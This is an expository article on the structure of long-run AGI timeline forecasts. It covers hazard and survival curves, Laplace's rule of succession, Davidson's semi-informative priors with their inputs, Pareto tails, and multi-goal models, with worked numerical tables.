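# How far long-run AI timeline forecasts depend on the structure of the model

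## Arrival dates, hazards and model structure

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. This definition follows Tom Davidson's 2021 report on the chance of AGI by 2036, and other writers define the term differently. A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date at which AI systems reach a stated milestone, whether AGI or something narrower. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) covers forecasts from expert surveys, prediction markets, projections from computing power and scenario analysis. It is a RAND Corporation review that language models largely drafted under the researchers' direction. According to the review, expected dates across these methods have moved from the middle of the century towards the near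 term over the past five years.

A forecast must include its milestone, because changing the milestone can move the date by decades. In a survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to use the machines, was 2116.

A forecast date also depends on the forecaster's reasoning. One forecaster may assume a fixed chance of success every year, another may list the problems that researchers still have to solve, and another may extend a trend to a level that seems sufficient. These forecasters can agree about the next ten years and still disagree widely about the next fifty.

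### The curves of a forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in year 1, 18% in year 2, 18% in year 3 and 27% in year 4. These add up to 73%, and the remaining 27% is the chance that AGI arrives later or never.

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Cumulative chance | Survival | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 90% | 10/100 = 10% |
| 2 | 18% | 28% | 72% | 18/90 = 20% |
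| 3 | 18% | 46% | 54% | 18/72 = 25% |
| 4 | 27% | 73% | 27% | 27/54 = 50% |

The cumulative curve is the running total, the chance that AGI has arrived by the end of each year. The survival curve is whatever remains, the chance that it has not. (The word comes from the statistics of lifetimes, where the event is a death.) The hazard is the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before, so it equals the chance for that year divided by the survival at the end of the year before. In symbols, if f(t) is the chance of arrival in year t, then

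F(t) = f(1) + … + f(t), S(t) = 1 − F(t), and h(t) = f(t) / S(t − 1),

where F is the cumulative curve, S the survival curve and h the hazard, with S(0) = 1.

Any one of these columns can be used to calculate the others. Survival is the product of the yearly chances of no arrival, each of which is one minus that year's hazard. At the end of year 4, it is 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.27. The chance of arrival in any year is the drop in survival over that year.

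Years 2 and 3 each have an 18% chance of arrival, but the hazard is higher in year 3. Less probability remains at the start of that year, so the same 18 points make up a larger share of it.

### Conditional and unconditional chances

The unconditional chance that AGI arrives in a given year is the chance someone would assign at the very start of the field. The hazard is the chance that AGI arrives in that year given that it has not arrived earlier, and over a long history it diverges from the unconditional chance.

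If the hazard has been exactly 1% in every calendar year from 1956 onwards, the usual birth date of AI as a field, an observer in 1956 who knew this would have given AGI a 7.7% chance of arriving between 2021 and 2036. The figure is low mainly because the observer would have given AGI a 48% chance of arriving by the end of 2020. Someone at the end of 2020 who has seen no AGI can rule out those years, so the chance of arrival by 2036 rises to 14.9% even though the hazard has not changed. Davidson's report addresses this conditional question, the probability of AI by 2036 given none by 2020, according to a review of timeline forecasts by the research organisation Epoch AI. A forecaster who does not know the hazard also has to estimate it, and 65 years without success are a reason to think it is low.

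The same arithmetic works on forecasts that give only a few points on a cumulative curve. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *My AI Opinions*, which defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. If 2027 ends without AGI and nothing else has changed the forecast, the chance of arrival by 2034 becomes 25/75, or a third. If 2034 also ends without AGI, the chance of arrival by 2045 becomes 25/50, or a half. If the hazard is constant within each period, it is about 5.6% a year from 2028 to 2034 and 6.1% a year from 2035 to 2045.

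Surveys often attach another kind of condition, that AGI arrives at all within some period. A recent example is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which surveyed AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (forecasters with strong track records) from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

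Multiplying by 0.8 removes the condition. The experts' chances of AGI become roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, with another 20% between then and 2100 and a 20% chance that it doesn't arrive by 2100. This is a rough reconstruction, because it combines medians from separate answers and need not match what any single panelist believes. On these numbers, AGI becomes more likely than not sometime between 2050 and 2065, rather than by 2050.

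From 2040 to the end of the century, the reconstructed hazard averages between 2% and 3% a year, which is close to flat. The hazards from the blog post were also close to flat. Yet the post's author argues mostly from a trend in the length of task that AI systems can complete, not from a fixed yearly chance, and expects the trend to pass human level near the early end of the schedule. A reader therefore cannot infer from a few points on a curve what kind of model, if any, produced them.

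### Structure and inputs

A model's structure is the set of quantities it contains and the way they combine to give an arrival date. An input is a number the modeller supplies within that structure, such as a growth rate or an initial chance of success. The distinction is useful, but it can usually be drawn in more than one place.

One simple model, A, has a constant hazard of 1% a year. In another, B, the hazard starts at 1% and grows by 3% a year, so it is 1.03% in the second year. The two models give nearly the same chance of AGI over ten years, 9.6% for A and 10.9% for B, but over fifty years the chance is 39% for A and 68% for B.

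This can be described as a difference of structure, since the hazard is constant in model A and rises in model B. It can be described equally well as a difference in one input to a single model, in which the hazard starts at some level and grows at some yearly rate. Model A is then the case where the growth rate is zero, and the whole gap between 39% and 68% comes from that rate. Anyone who claims that a forecast depends on structure therefore needs to say what the compared models have in common, which for A and B is the hazard in the first year.

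The same ambiguity turns up in published work. Davidson's model treats AI research as a series of trials, each with some chance of success. Epoch AI lists the definition of a trial (a calendar year, a month, a year of one researcher's work) alongside the chance of success on the first trial among the choices that affect the result, which makes the two look like settings of the same sort. But a version that counts calendar years and one that counts researchers' work could also be seen as different models, because they imply different patterns of hazards over time when the number of researchers grows. Another model in the review estimates the wait until the next great change in the mode of economic production. Its builder tried two standard distributions for that wait, the exponential and the Pareto, and the Pareto puts far more probability on very long waits. This choice affects the dates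 a good deal, but whether to call it structure or input is again partly a matter of taste.

When a new model gives a different forecast, the change may come from revised estimates rather than the new structure. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the project's earlier model and put full automation of coding about three to five years later. The forecasters attributed much of the change to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research before that point. They could have made the same revision in the old model.

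With that caution in place, three families of model cover most of the ground:

- In a constant-hazard model every trial, for instance every calendar year, has the same chance of producing AGI, whether or not the forecaster knows what that chance is.
- In a model with several required steps AGI arrives only once researchers have completed all of them, either in parallel or one after another.
- A threshold model extrapolates a measured quantity and dates the milestone to the moment when that quantity crosses a required level.

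Epoch AI's review contains an example of each kind of model. Davidson's report starts from repeated trials with a constant but unknown chance of success. Another model forecasts whole brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a human brain on a computer. Emulation requires enough computing power, a project that can pay for it, scans of sufficient resolution, and enough neuroscience to interpret the scans. In each of many runs, the modeller draws a random date for meeting each requirement, and emulation arrives on the latest of those dates. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" is a threshold model. Cotra uses comparisons with the brain and with evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system, and then estimates when developers will be able to afford that much. The threshold is very uncertain, with anchors from about 10^24 to 10^52 operations, so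 the model gives a spread of dates.

### What counts as long-run

Long-run forecasts reach several decades ahead and include the probability left over if AGI does not come soon. Models tend to differ most in these forecasts. In figures that Epoch AI collected in 2022 and 2023, the biological anchors model gave an 8% chance of its milestone by 2030, Davidson's model 6% and the brain emulation model 1%. By 2100 the chances were 78%, 20% and 88%. The emulation model had the lowest chance for 2030 and the highest for 2100, so no ranking of the models as "optimistic" or "pessimistic" holds at every date.

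The contrast is sharper if we assume no success by 2050. The biological anchors figures then imply a 58% chance of arrival by 2100, Davidson's imply 10% and the emulation figures imply 84%.

These numbers are now dated, and they do not isolate the effect of structure, because the inputs also differ, brain emulation is not the same milestone as AGI, and Epoch AI had to fill in some values by fitting a smooth curve to the known ones. Even so, in the review's interpretation, the tails of the distributions explain much of the gap between models built on broad historical base rates and models built on detailed trends in computing. The base-rate models leave a large probability on dates centuries away, which Epoch AI links to futures where AGI needs several breakthroughs that nobody has yet foreseen.

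The leftover probability also matters to people who expect AGI soon. Someone who gives a 60% chance to the next three years still has to distribute the other 40%, and if AGI doesn't arrive in that time, that 40% becomes the entire forecast. Arguments for an early date are often of little help in distributing it. In Astral Codex Ten's forecast, the 25% for dates after 2045 comes mostly from the author's residual worry about being fundamentally wrong about everything, with some allowance for thoughtful people who expect slow change. Those are good reasons to keep a tail, but they give almost no guidance on whether it should stretch to 2060 or to 2300.

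### Forecasts in late 2026

By November 2026 published forecasts differed by more than twenty years, though they did not all concern the same event. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, meaning that an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI researchers. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of reaching that milestone in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median of 2050, but for AGI rather than an automated researcher, and conditional on arrival before 2100. Their survey had also closed six months earlier, before the evaluation group METR reported on 5 November that AI development at Anthropic was running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. According to Mother Jones'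 *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), that report was the most influential new evidence behind the latest alarm, although Anthropic had redacted the most important data. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that experts and superforecasters had mostly been too slow in their forecasts for the preceding 18 months. This counts somewhat against the panel's later dates, though a miss on next year's benchmark scores is weak evidence about 2050. By contrast, Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued from internal data at OpenAI and Google that AI systems manage much shorter tasks in real research work than the influential near-term forecasts assume. Different milestones and survey dates explain some of the gap between 2027 and 2050, but probably not all of it. Sarma and colleagues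 observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

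## A constant chance per year when the chance is unknown

A constant-hazard model needs a value for the yearly chance of AGI, which nobody knows. The only direct evidence is past failure. By 2020, researchers had tried for 64 years without success. The observed success rate was zero, but few people would conclude from this that AGI is impossible.

### Laplace's rule of succession

Pierre-Simon Laplace studied the reverse of this problem. He imagined someone who knows nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen on each of n days, and asked how likely it is to rise tomorrow. The observed rate would put the chance at 100%, which is too high after only three days. Laplace assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance, p, of rising each day, and that before the first day all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally likely. Updating on n sunrises then gives a chance of (n + 1)/(n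 + 2) for tomorrow. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record and then taking the observed rate gives the same answer.

With AGI every observation is a failure, so after n failed years the chance for the next year is 1/(n + 2). Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), counts 64 failed years from 1956 to 2020, which gives 1/66, or about 1.5%, for 2021. The chance of sixteen more failures is

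65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81,

because everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator. That is 80%, which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

Davidson rejects this figure. In 1956, before any failures, the same rule gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, and people knew this in 1956. A forecaster who starts out far too hopeful will still be too hopeful in 2020, even after updating on the failures.

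He also objects that the rule's forecast depends on the length of a trial. A forecaster who counts in two-year steps gets 83% for the first ten years instead of 91%, and one who counts in months gets 99%, although nothing about AI research has changed. This dependence fades with time, and by 2020 a count in months gives the same 20% for 2036 as a count in years. In the discussion under *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI Timelines*, the forum post that announced his work, Davidson agreed that it fades, but replied that the unit stops mattering only after so many failures that Laplace's rule would have strongly predicted AGI by then. He attributed the problem to the 50% chance that the rule assigns to the first trial, whether the trial lasts a day or thirty years.

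### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson keeps the constant, unknown p and drops the assumption that all its values are equally likely at the start. In its place he puts a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves over the numbers from 0 to 1. Its two parameters work as counts of imaginary successes and failures, and Laplace's flat curve is the case with one of each. A forecast then needs four inputs:

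- The start date is the year from which failures count as evidence, usually 1956.
- The trial is a calendar year here, though Davidson also counts research effort and computing power.
- The first-trial probability, written 1/N, is the chance of success on the first trial, before any failure.
- The number of virtual successes, v, sets how fast the estimated chance falls as failures accumulate.

The update rule follows from counting. With v virtual successes and b virtual failures, the first-trial probability is v/(v + b). Setting this equal to 1/N gives v + b = vN. After n real failures the estimated chance of success on the next trial, E(p), is

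E(p) = v/(v + b + n) = v/(vN + n) = 1/(N + n/v).

Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100. After a hundred failures, the estimate falls to 1/200 with one virtual success, 1/110 with ten, and 1/1100 with a tenth of one. A high v therefore means the forecaster is already confident about how hard AGI is, so failures change the estimate little. Davidson credits two of his academic reviewers, Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, with the idea that a forecaster can justify a high v if past projects resembling AGI were all about equally difficult, and a low v if their difficulty varied widely. He settles on values between 0.5 and 1, mainly because values outside roughly that range produce updates that seem to him too large or too small.

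The length of a trial stops mattering if the forecaster sets the first-trial probability to match a chosen chance of AGI over a fixed period. For example, if AGI had a 10% chance of arriving in the first twenty years, then with one virtual success the first-trial probability must be 1/181 for yearly trials and 1/2161 for monthly ones. Both versions then give a 6.2% chance of AGI by 2036.

### The central case

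For calendar years, Davidson's central choice is a first-trial probability of 1/300, one virtual success and a start in 1956. The estimated chance after n failures is then 1/(300 + n), and the survival curve has a simple form, because the yearly chances of failure cancel just as they did under Laplace's rule:

S(T) = 299/300 × 300/301 × … × (298 + T)/(299 + T) = 299/(299 + T).

The probability that AGI has not arrived after 100 years of effort is 299/399, so there is a 25% chance that it arrives by then. The chance that it has arrived reaches 50% after 299 years, in 2255.

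A forecaster at the end of 2020 divides later values of this curve by its value after 64 years. The probability of no AGI by the end of 2036 is then 363/379, so the chance of AGI by then is 4.2%. By the end of 2100, the probability of no AGI is 363/443, and the chance of AGI is 18%. The hazard is 1/364 for 2021, not much below the original 1/300, and falls to 1/443 by 2100. The median date has moved much further, from 2255 to 2383, because each year without AGI adds a year to the median remaining wait and so moves the median date two years later.

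These numbers don't depend on what AI systems can do. Davidson compares his forecaster to someone who went into isolation in 1956 and heard each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI had not arrived. If 2026 ends without AGI, the hazard for 2027 will be 1/370, just as it would be if AI had stagnated since 2020. In 2021 he thought this omission made the model's near-term chances too high, because the best systems were far from AGI. In late 2026 it could just as well make them too low. He offers the model as a starting point, which a forecaster should adjust for evidence about progress.

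### Why the estimate falls while the chance stays constant

The model's hazard falls every year, even though the model assumes that the true chance, p, is constant, because the forecaster's estimate of p falls with each failure. For example, suppose p is either 2% or 0.2% a year, and both are equally likely at first. The hazard in the first year is their average, 1.1%. Sixty-four failures are much more probable if p is 0.2%, so after them the weight on 2% drops from a half to about 24%, and the hazard falls to 0.63%. After 264 failures, the weight on 2% is close to zero and the hazard is 0.21%.

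In this example the hazard can't fall below 0.2%, the lowest value the forecaster allowed. A beta distribution has no such floor. It leaves some probability on values of p arbitrarily close to zero, so a longer run of failures always shifts weight towards smaller values, and the hazard keeps falling. The survival curve then has a heavy tail, falling like a power of time and leaving much probability on very late dates. When T is large, 299/(299 + T) is close to 299/T, so multiplying T by ten cuts the survival probability to about a tenth. For other values of v, survival falls roughly as 1/T^v.

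When the forecaster knows the chance, failures don't change the estimate, so the hazard stays constant and survival falls exponentially, by the same proportion every year. The table compares this case with the one where the chance is unknown. The known chance is set at 1 in 347 a year so that both cases give AGI a 25% chance in the first century. The column for half a virtual success uses the same first-trial probability of 1/300.

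| Years of effort | No AGI yet, unknown chance, v = 1 | No AGI yet, unknown chance, v = 0.5 | No AGI yet, known chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75% | 77% | 75% |
| 300 | 50% | 58% | 42% |
| 1,200 | 20% | 33% | 3% |
| 5,000 | 6% | 17% | 0.00005% |
| 10,000 | 3% | 12% | less than one in a trillion |

The curves stay close for a century, differ somewhat after three, and are very different over thousands of years. When v is 1 or below, the tail is so heavy that the average waiting time is infinite, so a forecaster can quote a median from this model but not a mean.

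Davidson defends the falling hazard with an extreme case. It's reasonable to start with a chance of 1/300 a year, but unreasonable to keep that estimate after 10,000 years of sustained failure. A forecaster who claimed from the start to know the chance would have to keep it. The argument is convincing about the distant future but much weaker for the next few decades, when the two curves nearly coincide.

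The heavy tail also restricts what the model can represent. To match the view of a forecaster in 1956 who was 90% sure of AGI within a century, the model with one virtual success needs a first-trial probability of about 1/12, which puts half of the total probability in the first 11 years. The tail is so long that the model can reduce the probability left after a century to 10% only by concentrating probability in the early years. Davidson therefore advises against the framework for anyone with good reason to think AGI is very likely by a particular date.

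### Where the 1/300 comes from

A forecaster can't observe the first-trial probability, so Davidson estimates it separately from four reference classes, which are groups of past or present projects that resemble AGI.

The class he considers most relevant contains ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build. He lists 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. The list leaves out fields that failed. After trying to correct for this, he arrives at a yearly chance of 1/300 as a conservative estimate and 1/50 as an optimistic one, with 1/3000 as a lower bound. He checks the method against the technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020. If each had a high yearly chance of success, the same reasoning would predict an implausible number of transformative inventions per decade, which suggests a ceiling of about 1/100. The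 history of technologies that transformed work and society suggests a ceiling of 1/130, assuming there have been two. Notable mathematical conjectures have had about a 1/170 chance per year of being solved.

The conjectures have the best data, but Davidson ranks them as the least informative class because he doubts that solving one is much like building AGI. The classes most comparable to AGI have the weakest evidence. He calls all of the arguments fairly weak, favours a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, and accepts that others could reasonably differ from his figures by a factor of three or more. In the discussion under *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI Timelines*, he conceded that he might have chosen low values partly because he knew that AGI had not arrived. If so, the model would count the same failures twice, and its probabilities of AGI would be too low.

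No other input affects the near-term forecast as much. The figures below use one virtual success and a start date of 1956. The last three columns also assume no AGI by the end of 2020.

| First-trial probability | AGI in first 100 years | In 2021 | By 2036 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 99% | 1.5% | 20% | 55% |
| 1/50 | 67% | 0.88% | 12% | 41% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 0.61% | 8.9% | 33% |
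| 1/300 | 25% | 0.27% | 4.2% | 18% |
| 1/1000 | 9% | 0.09% | 1.5% | 7% |
| 1/3000 | 3% | 0.03% | 0.5% | 2.5% |

As the initial chance per year falls from 1/50 to 1/3000, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 12% to 0.5%. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to the framework, accordingly treats the choice of reference classes as one of the framework's most important parts. The table also bears on the common sceptical argument that AGI must be far off because people have tried for decades and failed. Sixty-four failures cut an initial chance of 1/100 by 39%, but they cut an initial chance of 1/1000 by only 6%. A forecast of 1.5% by 2036 comes almost entirely from assuming, as of 1956, that AGI would be very hard.

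The remaining inputs matter less, at least for 2036. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, lowering v from 1 to 0.5 reduces the chance by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.6%. The effect of v grows with the horizon, and with a first-trial probability of 1/100 the same change lowers the chance by 2100 from 33% to 23%. Moving the start date to 2000 raises the central 4.2% to 4.8%. Moving it to 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work, lowers it to 0.2% if every year counts equally. But technical progress was far slower in antiquity than it is today. When Davidson weights the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the time before 1956 adds up to between 139 and 220 modern years, and the chance by 2036 is about 3%.

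With one virtual success, choosing an earlier start date is equivalent to lowering the first-trial probability. A forecaster who started at 1/10 and has seen ten failures is now at 1/20, and will respond to all future evidence exactly like one who started at 1/20 and has seen no failures.

A single figure such as 4.2% also doesn't show how uncertain the forecaster is about p, because it is an average over all the possible values of p. In the central case, after 64 failures, there is a 90% chance that p lies between about 1 in 7,000 and 1 in 120 a year. The chance of AGI by 2036 would be 0.2% if p were at the bottom of that range and 12% if it were at the top.

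### Fallenstein and Mennen's Pareto distribution

An earlier paper, *Predicting AGI* (Fallenstein and Mennen, 2013), reached a heavy tail without a first-trial probability. It forecasts when researchers will have a clear path to AGI, rather than when AGI will arrive. It proposes a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of still waiting at time t, given no success by an earlier time t₀, is (t₀/t)^α for some positive α.

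One argument for a power law is dimensional analysis. If the forecaster knows of no natural timescale, the only one available is the time already passed, t₀, so the forecast can depend only on the ratio t/t₀. A power law is the only smooth survival curve with this property. Two other arguments use Laplace's rule with an unknown exponential hazard, and stable distributions. Stable distributions are the possible limits of sums of many independent random quantities, and all of them except the bell curve have power-law tails.

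With α = 1, the distribution gives an event that has not happened in 64 years a 50% chance of happening in the next 64 and a 20% chance in the next 16. These figures match Laplace's results because Laplace's rule becomes this Pareto distribution when the trials are very short. According to MIRI's *New Paper*, an announcement by the institute where Fallenstein worked, the practical lesson is to put much more emphasis on short-term strategies than a less skewed distribution with the same median would suggest. For instance, a bell curve centred 64 years ahead with a standard deviation of 25 years gives only about a 3% chance for the next 16 years. Since the heavy tail here comes with a high chance of early success, it is not in itself a reason for complacency.

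The dimensional argument assumes that the forecaster has no idea how long such a project usually takes. Davidson rejects that assumption. A Pareto distribution gives the same chance of success in the second year after one failed year as in the next thirty years after thirty failed ones, but people have always had reason to expect AGI to take more than a couple of years. His low first-trial probability supplies the missing timescale. His curves approach a Pareto distribution with α = v only once n/v is much larger than N, and in the central case n/v is 64 and N is 300. The forecast for this century therefore comes mostly from the reference classes. The record of effort would determine the forecast only after many centuries of failure, when Davidson would agree with Fallenstein and Mennen.

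### The objection that there was no first trial

Davidson calls the assumption of a constant chance unrealistic, and some readers think it invalidates the model. In the comments on the forum copy of *Grokking*, one critic argued that a "first trial" at AGI is not clearly defined and can't sensibly be given a probability. The critic wrote that early attempts at any specific invention have essentially no chance, and that success becomes nearly inevitable once the prerequisites are in place. Another commenter cited Thomas Edison, who tested thousands of plant materials as light bulb filaments, each with about the same chance of working. The critic replied that Edison's search was a short part of the light bulb's history. Inventors in ancient Greece could not have produced an electric light bulb, and the first patent for an incandescent one came about forty years before Edison's.

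Both descriptions fit the light bulb, but over different periods. A constant chance per year is a reasonable model of the search through candidate filaments, but a poor model of the century of work that made the search possible. AI research since 1956 looks more like that century of work, so the critic's argument is stronger for the early years.

Davidson has several replies. A forecaster who thinks that AGI had no chance in the first ten years can start counting in 1966, although he admits that the real chance would rise smoothly instead of jumping. One can also move to a model in which researchers must complete several steps. His most general reply, in an appendix on the mathematics, does without trials altogether. It starts from the unconditional chance that AGI arrives in year n, which for one virtual success is

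P(n) = b/[(b + n − 1)(b + n)], with b = N − 1.

This is a beta-geometric distribution. In the central case b is 299, and the chance that AGI first arrives in a given year falls slowly from 1/300 in the first year to about a quarter of that in year 300. A forecaster can use this curve directly to describe how many years of effort AGI might need, without mentioning a first trial or a constant p.

The reply removes the doubtful story about trials, but Davidson acknowledges that it also removes the reason for choosing this curve over others. He therefore argues that the choice makes little difference. He expects the chance by 2036 would change by less than a factor of two if the forecaster used another distribution and set its inputs in the same way, though he says his argument is not conclusive.

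One can check this for simple curves by fixing the chance in the first century at 25%. The beta-geometric curve then gives 4.2% by 2036 and 18% by 2100. A known constant chance gives 4.5% and 21%. A flat distribution, with the same unconditional probability in every year until it runs out after about 400 years, gives 4.8% and 24%. At each date, the three results are well within a factor of two of each other, even though the flat distribution has no tail.

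Robin Hanson, another reviewer, opened his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by complaining that readers of many mathematical papers have to dig for the key assumptions. One such assumption here is that all the curves spread their probability fairly evenly over the first century. Suppose instead that AGI could not have arrived before 2021, and that the whole 25% is spread evenly over the years from 2021 to 2056. The chance by 2036 is then 11%, more than twice the beta-geometric figure, with the same total for the century. Davidson would consider such a sharp concentration unjustified for someone deeply uncertain about how hard AGI is, but a forecaster who knows more about the remaining work may have grounds for it.

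## Models that require several steps, and why they come to agree

If AGI has a constant but unknown chance of arriving each year, it is more likely to arrive in the first year of research than in any later one. Davidson considers this unrealistic, since AGI seems to have had a better chance of arriving in 1970 than in 1957. He therefore extends his model so that researchers must finish several pieces of work before AGI arrives. This relaxes the assumption of a constant chance but, according to *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, has no particularly large effect on the final numbers. This is surprising, because a project with a hundred requirements sounds much harder than a project with one. The small effect depends on how Davidson sets up the comparison and on what his forecaster doesn't know.

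### Goals pursued in parallel

Davidson argues that AGI may require meeting several goals. It could require automating driving, teaching, consulting and so on through the economy. It could also require a set of research breakthroughs, such as good memory, good planning and the ability to learn from few examples. Forecasting AGI would then be like forecasting whether, by 2036, physicists will have a unified theory, a person will have landed on Mars and a building will stand more than a kilometre tall. The natural approach is to estimate the chance of each separately and multiply. A model with a single goal is accurate only if progress on all the goals is highly correlated. If even two of them are independent, Davidson thinks a model with several goals is better.

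In his conjunctive model, AGI requires k goals, which he calls conjuncts. Work on all of them starts in 1956, and AGI arrives in the year when researchers reach the last one. Each goal has its own constant, unknown chance per year, and the forecaster estimates that chance exactly as the simpler model estimates the chance of AGI itself. All the goals have the same inputs, including one virtual success. If the first-trial probability for a goal is 1/N, the chance of reaching it within T years is

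G(T) = T/(N − 1 + T),

and the chance of reaching all k goals within T years is

F(T) = G(T)^k.

Multiplying in this way assumes that the goals are independent. Under this assumption, even if researchers reach nine goals quickly, the forecaster cannot conclude that the tenth is likely to be easy, because the only evidence that counts for the tenth is how long researchers have worked on it without success. Davidson calls the assumption fairly unrealistic, but notes that it only has to hold approximately for two of the goals.

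To forecast from the end of 2020, he updates only on the fact that researchers had not reached all the goals by then. He makes no assumption about which goals remained, or how many, because his report is meant to avoid judgements about how far AI research has come.

### Steps taken in order

The goals in the conjunctive model are the end points of separate lines of work, so researchers can reach them in any order. Davidson also looked briefly at a sequential model, where researchers must complete each step before starting the next. Each step again has an unknown chance of success per year, independent of the others, and researchers can complete at most one step in a year. A model with ten steps therefore rules out AGI in the first nine years.

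The conjunctive model uses the longest of k waiting times, and the sequential model uses their sum. Past failure also affects the two forecasts differently. In the conjunctive model, researchers had spent 64 years on every unfinished goal by 2020, so each of those goals looks harder than it did in 1956. In the sequential model, they may have reached the seventh step only recently and not yet tried the eighth, in which case the forecaster has no evidence that the eighth is hard. As before, the forecast is conditional only on the whole sequence being incomplete in 2020.

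### Setting the models to the same total

Adding requirements makes the forecast for AGI later if everything else stays the same. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, a single goal has a 25% chance of success in the first century. The chance of achieving two independent goals, each with that probability, is 6%. The chance of AGI by 2036, given none by 2020, falls from 4.2% to 1.4%, and the chance by 2100 falls from 18% to 8%.

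To compare models with different numbers of goals, Davidson raises the first-trial probability of each goal as goals are added, so that every model gives AGI about a 25% chance in the first 100 years. The models then differ only in how they spread that probability over time. The first-trial probability is 1/300 for one goal, 1/100 for two, 1/60 for three, 1/30 for five, 1/17 for ten and about 42% for a hundred. The goals in the hundred-goal model are therefore fairly easy, and researchers would expect to reach most of them within a few years.

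He keeps the total fixed because he had already allowed for the difficulty of combining many achievements. The historical technologies he used to choose 1/300 probably also required several separate advances, and he chose a low figure partly because he thinks AGI requires unusually many. Lowering the total again would count the same consideration twice. Someone who hadn't allowed for it would need to lower the 25% before comparing the models.

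### A worked example with two goals

If there are two goals, each with a first-trial probability of 1/100, the chance of reaching one particular goal within T years is T/(99 + T).

| Years of effort | End of year | One goal reached | Both goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2020 | 64/163 = 39.3% | 15.4% |
| 80 | 2036 | 80/179 = 44.7% | 20.0% |
| 100 | 2056 | 100/199 = 50.3% | 25.3% |
| 144 | 2100 | 144/243 = 59.3% | 35.1% |

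Each value in the last column is the square of the value in the column before it. At the end of 2020, the forecaster learns that researchers have not reached both goals. That outcome had a probability of 84.6%, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is (20.0 − 15.4)/84.6, or 5.4%. The same calculation gives 23% for 2100.

These figures are moderately higher than the 4.2% and 18% from the single-goal model. The two models differ much more in the first year, when the chance of AGI is 1/300 with one goal and 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000 with two, a 33-fold difference.

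With a hundred goals, Davidson gets a 6.9% chance by 2036 and 30% by 2100. The chance by 2036 also rises with the number of goals when he uses other first-trial probabilities. If the single-goal model starts at 1/50, the chance by 2036 is 12% with one goal, 14% with two and 15% with a hundred. If it starts at 1/1000, the figures are 1.5%, 2.1% and 2.9%. He concludes that a forecaster who moves to a model with several goals should multiply the 2036 figure by between one and two.

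The next table shows the hazards.

| Year of effort | One goal | Two goals | 100 goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33% | 0.01% | effectively zero |
| 10 | 0.32% | 0.15% | 0.0002% |
| 25 | 0.31% | 0.27% | 0.09% |
| 50 | 0.29% | 0.34% | 0.37% |
| 100 | 0.25% | 0.34% | 0.46% |
| 200 | 0.20% | 0.27% | 0.35% |
| 1,000 | 0.077% | 0.087% | 0.093% |
| 10,000 | 0.0097% | 0.0099% | 0.0099% |

The hazard falls from the start in a model with one goal, but in a model with several it starts very low, rises for some decades and then falls slowly. The two-goal hazard overtakes the single-goal hazard in year 34, and the hundred-goal hazard overtakes it in year 42. According to Davidson, even a model with a thousand goals overtakes the single-goal model before year 50. From then on, the hundred-goal hazard stays below twice the single-goal hazard.

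The sequential model required simulations. Its results resemble those of the conjunctive model but are somewhat more extreme. With ten steps, the hazard stays low for longer and overtakes the single-goal hazard after about 50 years. After that, the two hazards stay within a factor of about two of each other. More steps keep the early probability low for longer and raise the later probability further.

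With two steps and continuous time, the curve can be calculated without simulation. A match at 25% requires a first-trial probability of about 1/75 for each step, which gives a 5.4% chance of AGI by 2036 and 24% by 2100. These results are almost the same as those for two goals in parallel, so with only two requirements it makes little difference whether researchers can work on them at the same time.

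### How much the matching point contributes

If two models give the same total probability for the first century, the one with less probability in the early decades must have more in the later ones. Adding requirements shifts probability later in this way, and the years from 2021 to 2036 are years 65 to 80 of the effort, late enough to gain from the shift. The extra requirements therefore raise the forecast for 2036 rather than lowering it.

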